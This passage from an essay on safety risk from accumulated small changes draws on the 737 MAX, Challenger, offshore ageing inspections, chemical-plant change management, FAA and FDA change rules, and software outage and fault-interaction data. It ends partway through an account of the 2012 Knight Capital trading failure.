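The differences between the two versions had sound engineering reasons. In early 2016, test pilots found that the nose also tended to rise at low speed, close to a stall. Slow flight does not produce a high g-force, so engineers had to remove the g-force condition for MCAS to work there. The tail also has less effect at low speed, so they had to let MCAS move it further.

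The first version of MCAS would activate wrongly only if a nose-angle sensor failed while the aircraft was in a violent manoeuvre, which airline passengers almost never experience. In the later version, a sensor failure alone was enough, so a false activation was more likely. It was also more serious, because MCAS moved the tail about four times as far and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

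The crew was the remaining barrier, and Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and stop it within about four seconds. In one of the company's own simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Business Jet Traveler lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the committee's main findings. An alert meant to warn crews when the two nose-angle sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft because the software tied it to an optional display.

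Boeing also weakened the barrier by leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In March 2016 it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission. The first version of MCAS would rarely operate, and Boeing wanted crews of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The officials who agreed did not know that MCAS now worked at low speed. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, Boeing expected pilots to cope with malfunctions of a system they had never heard of.

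A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 with 157 (Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). In both crashes, MCAS acted repeatedly on a false reading from one sensor. A House committee concluded that the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure" (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

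The two inquiries explain the gap in the FAA's knowledge differently. The committee accused Boeing of concealing information. The technical review found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, and that the documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Both may be true, but they call for different remedies. Making someone responsible for assessing the complete function would help with fragmentation, but a company that wanted to hide a change could mislead that person too. The review recommended that regulators evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, which is important for a model that Boeing had certified as an amendment to a 1967 design.

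After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. That estimate was for a future fleet of several thousand aircraft, but fewer than 400 were in service at the time. If the risk were proportional to the number of aircraft, the chance of another crash within five months would have been 1 or 2 per cent. A second aircraft did crash within that time, so either this was very bad luck or the estimate was much too low.

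### Theories of drift

Researchers have drawn several general theories from accidents like these. In a 1997 paper on risk management, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen describes people working inside three limits. The organisation fails if costs go too high, the staff cannot cope if the workload goes too high, and accidents happen beyond the third limit. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, so both tend to move the operation towards the accident limit. They notice the savings at once but usually miss the loss of safety, because weakening one barrier in a system that has several seldom causes visible harm.

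Rasmussen adds that one person's distance from the limit depends on what others have done to the other barriers. An AWACS controller who stopped handing over helicopters took a small risk if the fighter pilots had a schedule that listed helicopter times, and a large one if they did not. The controller had no easy way to find out whether they had one.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a standard can loosen while everyone follows procedure. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber rings should have sealed. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. When engineers first found damage in 1981, they analysed it, judged it tolerable and recommended that the shuttle fly again. Each safe return then became evidence that this much damage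 was acceptable, and slightly worse damage was later judged against a looser standard. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. It resembles the sliding comparison in drug trials, except that nobody had planned to change the rings.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire*, a book about the Black Hawk shootdown, describes "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for a situation in which every unit depends closely on the others. On most days the units barely affect one another, so each adapts the rules to suit its own work and nothing goes wrong. When the units do depend on one another, each still expects the rest to follow the written rules, although it has stopped following some of them itself.

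Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some systems are prone to accidents because they have many hidden connections and one event quickly leads to the next. In such systems, small failures will sometimes combine in a way that nobody foresaw and nobody has time to stop. Perrow regards these accidents as a normal property of the systems, and they could happen on the first day of operation, before any drift.

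If Rasmussen, Vaughan or Snook is right, hazard should tend to rise with time since the last full review, and comparing current practice with a fixed baseline should help. In Perrow's view, time matters only if the system has become more complicated, and adding another safeguard might even make things worse because the safeguard has connections of its own. Snook's remedy would have done little for the MAX, because Boeing's engineers wrote the new MCAS into the official design. Practice therefore matched procedure, but the assessment of the procedure was out of date.

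Leveson and Dulac (2009) treat Perrow's theory as one of two prominent sociological approaches to safety and contrast both with a third that draws on engineering. *Beyond Normal Accidents* makes a strong case against Perrow's pessimism. Engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario, but they can analyse hazards and rule out whole classes of accident, for instance by using harmless materials or plugs that fit only one way. Similarly, they could see that an exposed hot pipe should not run beside a fuel tank without predicting an overflow during refuelling.

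Each theory can explain nearly any accident after the fact, so fitting a particular accident gives it little support. The Nimrod accident fits Perrow's theory if one stresses the duct and the fuel, and Vaughan's if one stresses the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Accident investigators already know the outcome, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People tended to rate the outcome they had been told about as likely all along. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called the Nimrod fire "an accident waiting to happen", but by his own dates it happened about 17 years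 after the last of the three design changes.

Investigators also have to choose what to include. An official who knew the Black Hawk investigation told GAO that more than 130 separate mistakes were involved. Nobody seems to have counted the mistakes on a day without an accident. Several of the mistakes, such as the wrong code and the missing flight times, were routine, so they were also present on many safe days. They may still have been necessary for the accident, but they cannot explain why it happened on that day.

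Investigators emphasized different causes of the shootdown, though they had the same evidence. The accident board described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the top. An Air Force task force settled on two failures, one by the AWACS crew and one by the pilots. Victims' families pointed to the discipline of F-15 pilots, which the board had left out and GAO found to be a real problem. Details also change in retelling. GAO dates a safety meeting about pilots' conduct to late February or early March, while Leveson and colleagues place it a week before the shootdown, apparently confusing it with a later incident. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson asks for a less subjective way to understand why accidents occur, a fair request given how much these accounts differ.

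Memorable accidents are also poor evidence about trends. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Safety* (1996) reports that the Air Force's safety record was not deteriorating. The service had three disasters in 1994, including this one, and the public could easily have concluded from them that flying was getting more dangerous.

The most serious gap is that accident investigations provide no data on similar systems that changed just as much and had no accident. Suppose 18 out of 20 operations that had accidents had accumulated many unreviewed changes. If 90 out of 100 comparable operations without accidents had also done so, the odds of having accumulated many such changes are 9 to 1 in both, and the changes don't distinguish the two groups. If only 60 of the 100 had, the odds are 9 to 1 against 1.5 to 1, and operations with many unreviewed changes have about six times the odds of an accident.

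Defenders of accident studies can reply that investigators don't depend on counting, because they can often show how a change did harm by examining the machine. For example, engineers can feed the MCAS software a false reading in a simulator and watch it push the nose down, then restore the g-force condition and see that it no longer does. This lets them establish that the change mattered without comparing a second airline. Some of the warnings, such as the helicopter pilots' complaint in 1993 and the ruptured duct in 2004, also date from before the accidents, so they were not invented in hindsight. But investigators may have used hindsight to pick them out from hundreds of other complaints that led to nothing.

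I think the reply succeeds for the question of how a particular accident happened.

Simulation can show what a fault does, but it is much less useful for estimating how often accumulated changes lead to accidents, because it can't show how many other altered systems had similar faults without causing harm.

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers worried about the cold looked mainly at earlier flights with damaged O-rings. Some of those launches had been cold and others warm, so the engineers saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights. All four launches with a joint temperature of 63°F (17°C) or lower had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. The engineers could have seen this pattern before the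 launch if they had also plotted the undamaged flights.

In the Black Hawk case, the head of an F-16 squadron in the same operation had gone out of his way to get the helicopters' flight times, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. F-15 pilots did not normally fly that low, and their squadron did not get the times. The task force commander flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter schedules in their briefings and assumed that every squadron had them. The F-16s had no shootdown of this kind. One squadron's record is weak evidence that having the times prevented one, but the comparison does show that the missing information was available to anyone who asked.

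Knowing how people work on ordinary days can also settle a dispute about causes. Snook attributes the failure to hand over the helicopters partly to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat together. Leveson and colleagues object that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat in their usual places. If they are right, repairing the terminal would probably not have changed much.

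The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same MAX with the same sensor fault, switched off the electric controls for the tail and landed safely. A third pilot was in the cockpit, so the outcome may have depended on having an extra person to think about the problem. Boeing's KC-46 military tanker also has a version of MCAS, but that version compares two sensors. The tanker has had no such crashes, which fits the engineering explanation that the single sensor was a large part of the danger. This is weak evidence by itself, because far fewer tankers than airliners were flying and their crews train differently.

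To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose cases before knowing the outcomes, such as every squadron in an operation or every aircraft type with a major software revision, and then count both changes and accidents. Serious accidents would usually be too rare for this, but near misses might not be. In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters repeatedly locked radar onto them. A monthly count of radar locks on Black Hawks, divided by the number of helicopter flights, could have shown before anyone was killed whether the operation was getting more dangerous.

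## Industrial reviews and safety rules for accumulated changes

Inspectors who visit a working plant don't know which of its changes, if any, will lead to an accident, so hindsight can't mislead them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, inspected offshore oil and gas installations to see how well operators handled gradual change. Engineers have since devised reviews to find such change, and some regulators have rules about when a series of small changes needs a new assessment.

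### Key Programme 4

From 2004 to 2007, in Key Programme 3, HSE examined the maintenance of safety-critical equipment on nearly 100 North Sea installations, about 40 per cent of the total. According to slides distributed by UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, infrastructure was in poor condition on more than half of them. Goff and colleagues reproduce photographs from the programme. One shows a temporary refuge, a shelter that should protect the crew from fire or explosion for up to an hour. It had corroded until it could no longer support its own weight and had been propped up on blocks. In another, a scaffolding pole stands directly in front of a nozzle meant to spray a pressure vessel with water during a fire.

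HSE launched Key Programme 4 (KP4), on ageing, in the summer of 2010, when many fixed platforms had outlived their original design life or soon would, according to SHP's *HSE's offshore inspection programme to target ageing structures* (2010). The inspections took place onshore and offshore between 2011 and 2013 (HSE, *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations*). Energy Voice reported that they covered 33 installations under a range of operators. That was roughly one in eight if the total had not changed since the earlier programme.

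The inspectors found that the industry had insufficient systems for dealing with creeping change, and HSE recommended that operators use audits to find it. Goff and colleagues, who helped analyse the inspection data, do not say how many of the 33 installations fell short, so the finding is an expert judgement about the sample as a whole rather than a rate. It concerns operators' ability to notice creeping change and does not measure how much had occurred.

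Other KP4 findings help explain why operators missed accumulated change. *Beyond Design Life Expectations Phase 2 Technical Report*, prepared for Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR), lists outdated drawings and equipment lists, missing data, and audits that mostly followed earlier audits instead of considering future needs. KP4 also found evidence that an installation's age does not reliably predict its condition or how often it leaks, so operators cannot find accumulated change just by inspecting the oldest platforms.

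*Data Trending to Support Ageing and Life Extension (ALE)* (Chambers and Harte, 2015) reported that operators did almost no trend analysis to support decisions about ageing. Maintenance databases typically recorded only whether an item had passed. If a pipe wall must be at least 6 mm thick and three inspections in a row measure 9, 8 and 7 mm, such a database records three passes, even though the wall is getting close to the limit. The measurements themselves may be in a contractor's files or in a spreadsheet that gets lost when an engineer leaves. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that some records never reached the new owner when a large company sold a platform to a smaller one.

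### What management of change misses

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires management of change for processes that use large amounts of dangerous chemicals, under 29 CFR 1910.119. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also tell staff about the change before the process restarts and update the affected documents. This is a sensible way to review a single proposed change, if someone recognises it as a change.

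Sometimes nobody reviews a change. *Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Early ferries of this type had a door that lifted like a visor, so the captain could see from the bridge whether it was open. A later design opened sideways, out of the captain's sight. The new door never went through a change review, and managers ignored several captains who asked for indicator lights.

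Temporary changes can outlast the reasoning that justified them. Offshore, an operational risk assessment allows production to continue with a degraded safeguard, usually with other precautions in place. Goff and colleagues report that some assessments stay open for a long time because spare parts or skilled staff are unavailable, or because the problem no longer seems urgent. Several may be open for the same equipment, and their combined effect is hard to assess. For thirty years, workers at BP's Texas City refinery had put temporary trailers near hazardous equipment during maintenance shutdowns. An explosion at the refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the presence of trailers close to a distillation column increased the death toll.

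OSHA's rule also exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. But the specification may be out of date. For example, as an oil reservoir is depleted, its fluids can contain more hydrogen sulphide, which speeds up corrosion. If a fitter replaces a worn pipe with an identical one, the replacement is exempt as long as it meets the specification, even if that type of pipe is no longer suitable for the fluid.

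Even a reviewed change may look too minor to matter. Some offshore operators had cranes certified for lifting people. When the cranes needed repairs to stay certified, the operators gave up the certification instead. This saved money and seemed harmless until they needed to lift people off the installation onto another vessel.

OSHA partly addresses these gaps by requiring a team to update the hazard analysis of the whole process at least every five years. The employer also has to keep each analysis for the life of the process, so a team could compare the current plant with the first analysis. But the rule doesn't require that comparison, and a busy team may update only the latest version.

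### The acrylic acid tank

A tank of acrylic acid exploded at a chemical plant in Himeji, Japan, in September 2012, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 people. *Several Small Changes Can Add Up to a Big Problem* (2018), a one-page bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains how earlier changes made the explosion possible.

The tank held acid on its way from one distillation column to the next. The plant originally kept it full, and a pump moved acid from the bottom to the top so that all of it mixed and flowed past a cooling coil. Later the plant kept the tank at a lower level and returned the acid through a nozzle near the bottom. Hot water around the feed pipe had kept the acid from freezing, but the plant replaced the water with steam. Someone also removed a steam trap, which drains condensed water from a steam line, and this made the pipe's temperature harder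 to control.

On the day of the explosion, a test of the second column stopped the flow out of the tank, and the acid gradually rose to its original level. The acid above the coil no longer mixed with the cooler acid below, and warm acid kept flowing in. Acid molecules began to join in pairs. This reaction gives off heat, and the plant's chemical inhibitor could not stop it. The heat eventually set off a much more violent reaction, in which the molecules join into long chains. The tank had no thermometer, so the first sign of trouble was vapour escaping from a vent.

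The dangerous level was the tank's original one, so a reviewer who compared only that setting with the original design would have found no difference. A full tank was safe when the acid returned to the top, and acid returning near the bottom apparently caused no trouble while the level was low. The combination of high level and bottom return was new. A comparison with a fixed baseline therefore has to cover the whole configuration, because restoring one old setting in a plant that has otherwise changed may create a hazard.

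AIChE advises workers to use the management of change procedure for every change, however small, and to analyse the risk to the whole system. Analysing the risk to the whole system is harder because the procedure normally begins with one proposed change.

### A review for creeping change

After KP4, the Energy Institute commissioned a review method called creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID), which starts from the plant's current state. Goff and Holroyd (2017) explain how it works in *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*.

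The organisers first choose what to study. A whole site or a large section of plant works best, because a small, simple system may not have changed enough to produce a useful discussion. If they want to study one piece of equipment, they should discuss the site and the organisation first.

They then assemble a team of process safety, mechanical and electrical engineers, managers, and the people who operate and maintain the plant, who know what the equipment is really like. A chair with some independence from the site leads the discussion, and a scribe keeps the record. Because senior managers sit beside technicians, the chair has to make clear that nobody will suffer for raising an uncomfortable subject.

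The team has diagrams and photographs, but the method Goff and Holroyd describe has no step for choosing a baseline. In practice, people compare the plant with its drawings and with what they remember. Either may be wrong, and people who joined last year don't remember the plant before then. The team could improve on this by bringing the last full hazard study and listing every way the plant now differs from it.

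The chair next works through keywords on four themes: equipment and infrastructure, processes, workforce and organisation, and ageing. If a keyword does not start a discussion, the chair asks an open question. The study leaders also have extra prompts, not shown to participants, to use if the conversation stalls.

For each problem, the scribe records the keyword, the details, the possible consequences and safeguards, and any action needed, with a person responsible, a deadline and a priority. A study of this kind normally takes one day, while the Energy Institute says that updating a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) takes several days or weeks. In a HAZOP, a team goes through the process section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, there were more flow than intended, or none.

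The developers tried out the method at three sites belonging to the energy company Centrica.

| Site | What the team studied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station | The whole site in the morning, a steam dump in the afternoon | The ageing steam dump was in use more often than its designers had intended |
| Onshore gas terminal | One section of plant | The site had recently updated its HAZOP, but the team still found problems, some of them due to changes made to solve other problems |
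| Offshore gas storage facility | The whole site | Only one person who worked offshore attended, for half the day, and added a great deal |

Across the three sites, the teams found hardware faults, problems with updating diagrams and a missing set of rules for overriding automatic shutdowns. One study had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another job. These findings were useful, but most are single weaknesses. Goff and Holroyd's summary does not describe a case where a team worked out how several changes combined to create a hazard.

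This was a very limited test. It lasted three days at one company, the people running the studies were developing the method, and they added keywords as they went. No second team examined the same sites by another method, so nobody knows which problems an ordinary review would have found.

The first two teams also scored some problems for frequency and consequence, but the developers dropped the scores because they added little. That is understandable in a one-day screening study, but it means the study produces a list of actions without the estimate of combined risk that a nuclear plant's risk model provides.

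### Delta HAZOP and trends

Trish Kerin proposes a different review in *It All Adds up...the Impact of Cumulative Changes on Safety and Production*. In her example, a small Cessna lost all engine power just after taking off from Moorabbin airport in Australia on 21 December 1999, and the pilot landed on the grass at the end of the runway. Australian investigators concluded that a series of changes in how a refinery made the fuel had allowed a corrosion inhibitor to contaminate it. The contamination grounded up to 5,000 aircraft.

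Kerin's method, Delta HAZOP, is a more holistic review than an ordinary HAZOP and is meant to find the effects of cumulative changes. CCHAZID still uses keywords, applied to kinds of change, while Delta HAZOP is meant to uncover risks that a keyword approach may miss. The fuel case shows why a review might need to extend beyond the plant, since the harm occurred in other people's aircraft. But Kerin claims only that the method may have helped, and the changes responsible are much easier to identify once someone knows that the inhibitor got into the fuel.

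Workshops also happen only occasionally, but between them operators can count signs that safeguards are weakening. Gyenes describes 21 such measures, including unfinished change reviews on safety-critical equipment, temporary procedures still in use, and postponed maintenance. In the eleven weeks before the oil refinery fire of June 2000, staff tried to start the unit 19 times and succeeded only seven times. A count of start-ups would have drawn attention to the stress on the pipework, though not to the faulty connection.

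HSE's *Benefits of data management and data trending in the UK Continental Shelf* reports that offshore companies had not identified suitable advance indicators for managing ageing. Chambers and Harte point out that the companies could create some from data they already had, by plotting measures of present condition over time to forecast future condition. Fuel leaks on the Nimrod aircraft rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year, but nobody plotted them over time.

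### Aviation's changed product rule

Aircraft makers usually modify a design that already has a type certificate (the regulator's approval) instead of designing a new aircraft. An FAA rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which edition of the safety standards the modified design must meet.

By default, a changed product must meet the edition of the certification standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer may use an older edition if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. The rule takes account of accumulation by requiring the FAA to consider the change in context with all previous relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if the product loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid. A separate rule, 14 CFR 21.19, requires a new type certificate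 if a change is so extensive that it needs a substantially complete investigation.

The FAA's advisory circular 21.101-1B gives the example of a manufacturer that proposes to make an aircraft 5 per cent heavier, after earlier increases of 10 and 15 per cent that did not lead to newer standards. Under the circular, the FAA should treat the proposal as an increase of about 30 per cent, because the total includes every increase since the FAA last updated the standards that apply to the design.

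Even after a significant change, though, older standards can still apply to parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or where meeting the new standards would be impractical or would not materially improve safety. The process also produces a list of standards without estimating the combined hazard, so a design could meet every standard on the list and still contain a dangerous interaction.

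The international review of the 737 MAX found that the process for certifying design changes worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors. It recommended criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and needs a new certificate. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to improve the process, including by adding the whole-aircraft evaluation the review had recommended.

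### Medical devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. After the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the device, 21 CFR 807.81 requires a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change in intended use.

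Under 2017 FDA guidance, a manufacturer should compare each modified device with the most recently cleared version and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. If the FDA cleared version A and the company then made B, C and D without a new submission, it should compare E with A. However, the company itself decides whether the changes require a new submission and keeps its reasoning on file, so the FDA may not discover a mistaken decision until it inspects the company or patients come to harm.

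The baseline also moves with every new clearance. Each device needs only to be equivalent to a predicate, so small losses in safety or effectiveness can add up over a long chain of clearances, a problem that drug researchers call bio-creep. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip back through 95 devices over more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial, and the manufacturer recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine concluded that the FDA should replace the 510(k) procedure, because comparing a device with an earlier one generally does not establish that either is safe and effective.

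Higher-risk devices go through a stricter procedure, but manufacturers often change those too. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) found that from 1979 to 2012 the FDA approved 77 original applications for implanted heart devices, such as pacemakers, and 5,829 supplements to them. The median was 50 supplements per original application. Many supplements covered minor changes, but after 50 of them a device may differ considerably from the one tested in the original trial.

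A newer arrangement lets a manufacturer get a series of changes authorised in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA has since issued guidance on plans for devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will test them, and assesses their impact. The assessment should compare each modified version with the unmodified device. It should also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

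To keep the baseline for comparison from shifting, the law requires a later device that uses this one as its predicate to be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version altered under the plan.

| | Aircraft designs | Cleared medical devices | Devices with an agreed change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of reference | The design when the FAA last updated its applicable standards | The version most recently cleared | The version that the FDA authorised with the plan |
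| Who judges the change | The FAA | The manufacturer, at first | The manufacturer, using tests that the FDA has accepted |
| What triggers more review | A change that is significant in context with earlier ones | Changes that together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A change outside the plan, if it meets the ordinary test for a new submission |

An agreed plan is the only one of these arrangements that explicitly covers how planned changes affect one another. But it covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee and describe. A hospital that connects the device to new software may create an interaction that neither the manufacturer nor the FDA considered.

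### Whether these reviews prevent accidents

No published study seems to compare accident rates at plants that use CCHAZID or Delta HAZOP with rates at similar plants that do not. The available trends are hard to interpret. HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025) notes that in 2018, five years after the KP4 inspections ended, HSE was concerned about stagnating safety performance offshore. The platforms were five years older by then, and performance might have been worse without KP4, so this does not show that the inspections failed.

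The size of the problem is uncertain. An HSE study of incident databases, summarised by ONR, estimated that 60 per cent of potential major accidents involved the integrity of equipment or its controls, and that half of those, about 30 per cent of the total, were related to ageing. The study relied heavily on judgement because many of the incident reports were brief, and the ageing figure includes ordinary corrosion as well as combinations of changes.

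A proper test would probably have to count leaks instead of major accidents. By the approximation used earlier for incident counts, if a yearly review prevented one leak in five, researchers would need to record about 350 leaks at sites without the review and 280 at an equal number of sites with it. If each site without the review had one leak every two years, the test would last nearly six years, even with all of the roughly 250 British offshore installations taking part, half in each group. HSE would also have to assign the reviews at random, because managers who volunteer for them may already run safer plants.

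## Evidence from software outages and fault records

Large internet companies change their software many times a day and write reviews of most serious failures, so they can count things that chemical plants and airlines seldom can. Most of these counts are about outages, when a service stops working or works badly for its users.

### The share of outages that follow a change

Roughly 70 per cent of outages result from changes to a live system, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on running large services. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* breaks outages down by trigger, using thousands of written reviews of outages from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37 per cent and new configurations 31 per cent, for a total of 68 per cent. Hardware accounted for only 2 per cent.

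The total depends on what counts as a change. Google lists a change in users' behaviour as the trigger of another 9 per cent and a "service provider change" as the trigger of 5 per cent. If both count, the total rises to 82 per cent.

Other samples give lower figures. Subbu, in *Incidents*, also found that change was the most common trigger, but it accounted for only about a third of the harm to customers. Subbu weighted each incident by its effect on customers, while Google counted each outage once. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, a peer-reviewed 2016 study by Haryadi Gunawi and colleagues, used news coverage and public reports of 597 outages at 32 internet services. Upgrades made up 16 per cent of the causes they could identify, and configuration errors another 10 per cent. But the reports gave no cause for more than half of the outages, and some of the failures listed as bugs may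 also have followed a change.

Google's count ends in 2017, and a few prominent cases since then can't establish a current percentage. Two of the best-known outages of 2025, at Google and Cloudflare, followed configuration changes, but in October 2026 Google Cloud lost service in part of its London region because the external power supply failed.

Like accident investigations, these counts leave out the changes that did no harm, so they don't show how likely a single change is to cause an outage. Suppose changes trigger seven of a service's ten outages in a year. If its engineers made 100 changes that year, 7 per cent of them led to an outage, but if they made 10,000, only 0.07 per cent did.

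The counts also don't show which outages needed more than one change. The percentages for Google's eight triggers add up to exactly 100, so Google apparently assigned each outage only one trigger. An outage that needed both an old change and a new one appears under the new one. Google's separate list of root causes puts 17 per cent of outages under "complex system behaviors", but some of the 41 per cent listed under software could also have needed two changes.

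Strict reviews of large changes can lead developers to make many small changes that nobody reviews together. Where one team writes software and another keeps it running, the second team tends to impose reviews on launches. Google observes that the developers then have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates".

Google uses error budgets to limit the total harm from all changes, however small each one is. A service that aims to be available 99.99 per cent of the time can be down for about 53 minutes a year, and its managers may stop new releases once the quarter's allowance is used up. Error budgets suit outages, which are frequent and mostly reversible. For a rare disaster, none of the budget would be used until the disaster happened.

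### How many conditions a fault needs

Researchers at NIST used fault records to measure how often a failure needs a combination of conditions. For each fault, they counted the conditions that had to hold at once to trigger it. If a microwave oven fails only when its power is on high and its timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, examined 194 reports of critical bugs in the Mozilla browser and 171 bug reports for the Apache web server. The table combines their results with the number of tests for an imaginary device that has 20 settings with ten possible values each.

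| Conditions together | Browser bugs that need this many or fewer | Server bugs that need this many or fewer | Combinations of values to cover in the device | Fewest possible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 42% | 200 | 10 |
| 2 | 76% | 70% | 19,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 95% | 89% | 1.14 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | 97% | 96% | 48 million | 10,000 |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 1.6 billion | 100,000 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 39 billion | 1 million |

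Testing one condition at a time would have missed 71 per cent of the browser bugs and 58 per cent of the server bugs. Testing every combination of 20 settings with ten values each would take 10²⁰ tests, which is impossible, but finding the bugs in these records didn't require it. Each test gives a value to all 20 settings, so it covers one combination of values for each of the 190 pairs and 4,845 groups of four.

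If each setting has *v* values, covering every combination of values in every group of *n* settings takes at least *v*ⁿ tests. Real test sets are somewhat larger. One program covered all pairs for the device in 180 tests, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that all groups of four would take about 20,000. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, so going from 20 settings to 40 would add roughly a quarter. Going from pairs to groups of three multiplies the minimum by ten, because each of the device's settings has ten values.

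The proportions vary between kinds of software:

- **Medical devices:** Of 342 recalls over 15 years, 109 had enough detail to classify. All but three of these needed no more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.
- **Spacecraft planning software:** Tests of all pairs found more than 80 per cent of the bugs in planning, but only about half of those in the engine and interfaces.
- **Operating systems:** Single values triggered more than 80 per cent of the errors found in certain functions of 15 commercial systems.
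- **A NASA data system:** Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo classified 329 error reports from its development and again found that a few conditions were enough.

No failure needed more than six conditions in the ten data sets shown in slides from SBA Research (2019), which include later data from MySQL, Apache and the operating system NeoKylin. Kuhn's *Our Research Program* reports that the limit of six has held for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports. However, a fault that needs seven conditions would appear rarely and be hard to reproduce, so it might never be recorded in a form anyone could classify. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence from six early studies "certainly not conclusive".

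The counts are imprecise. Apache reports often gave the conditions as a list of configuration settings, many of which may have been irrelevant. Some Mozilla reports identified a faulty function but not the conditions under which the program would reach it. Kuhn and Reilly also had trouble classifying problems that users caused by misconfiguring the product, so the counts probably omit some configuration mistakes.

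Heavy use may increase the proportion of remaining faults that need several conditions to occur, because users and testers find simpler faults early. Kuhn (2012) raises this possibility by comparing medical devices, with hundreds of users, to browsers and servers, with tens of millions. The comparison is consistent with the idea, though these products also differ in size and purpose. If the idea is right, testing one change at a time is least adequate for old, popular services, where people probably trust it most.

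These studies count the conditions that trigger a failure rather than the changes that led to it. For example, Kuhn and colleagues classify the loss of the rocket Ariane 5 as needing only one condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. But that velocity was dangerous only because engineers had reused software from Ariane 4. Finding out how many changes were needed for a failure requires tracing its history.

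### Three failures

Companies and regulators have published histories of three well-known failures. In each, a latent condition (a weakness that did no harm by itself) was present before the trigger.

| | Latent condition | Trigger | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Unused code that no longer knew when to stop, still present on one server after an update | Orders with a flag that started the unused code | A loss of more than $460 million |
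| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New code that crashed if certain fields were blank | A policy with blank fields | Errors in many services worldwide, for up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A database query that relied on seeing only one set of tables, and a program that failed if a file was too long | A permission change that made a second set of tables visible | About three hours of widespread errors on websites |

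#### Knight Capital

Knight, an American stockbroker, used a program called an order router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program. They did not retest Power Peg, presumably because nobody used it.

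In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once started Power Peg. Knight installed the code over several days from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

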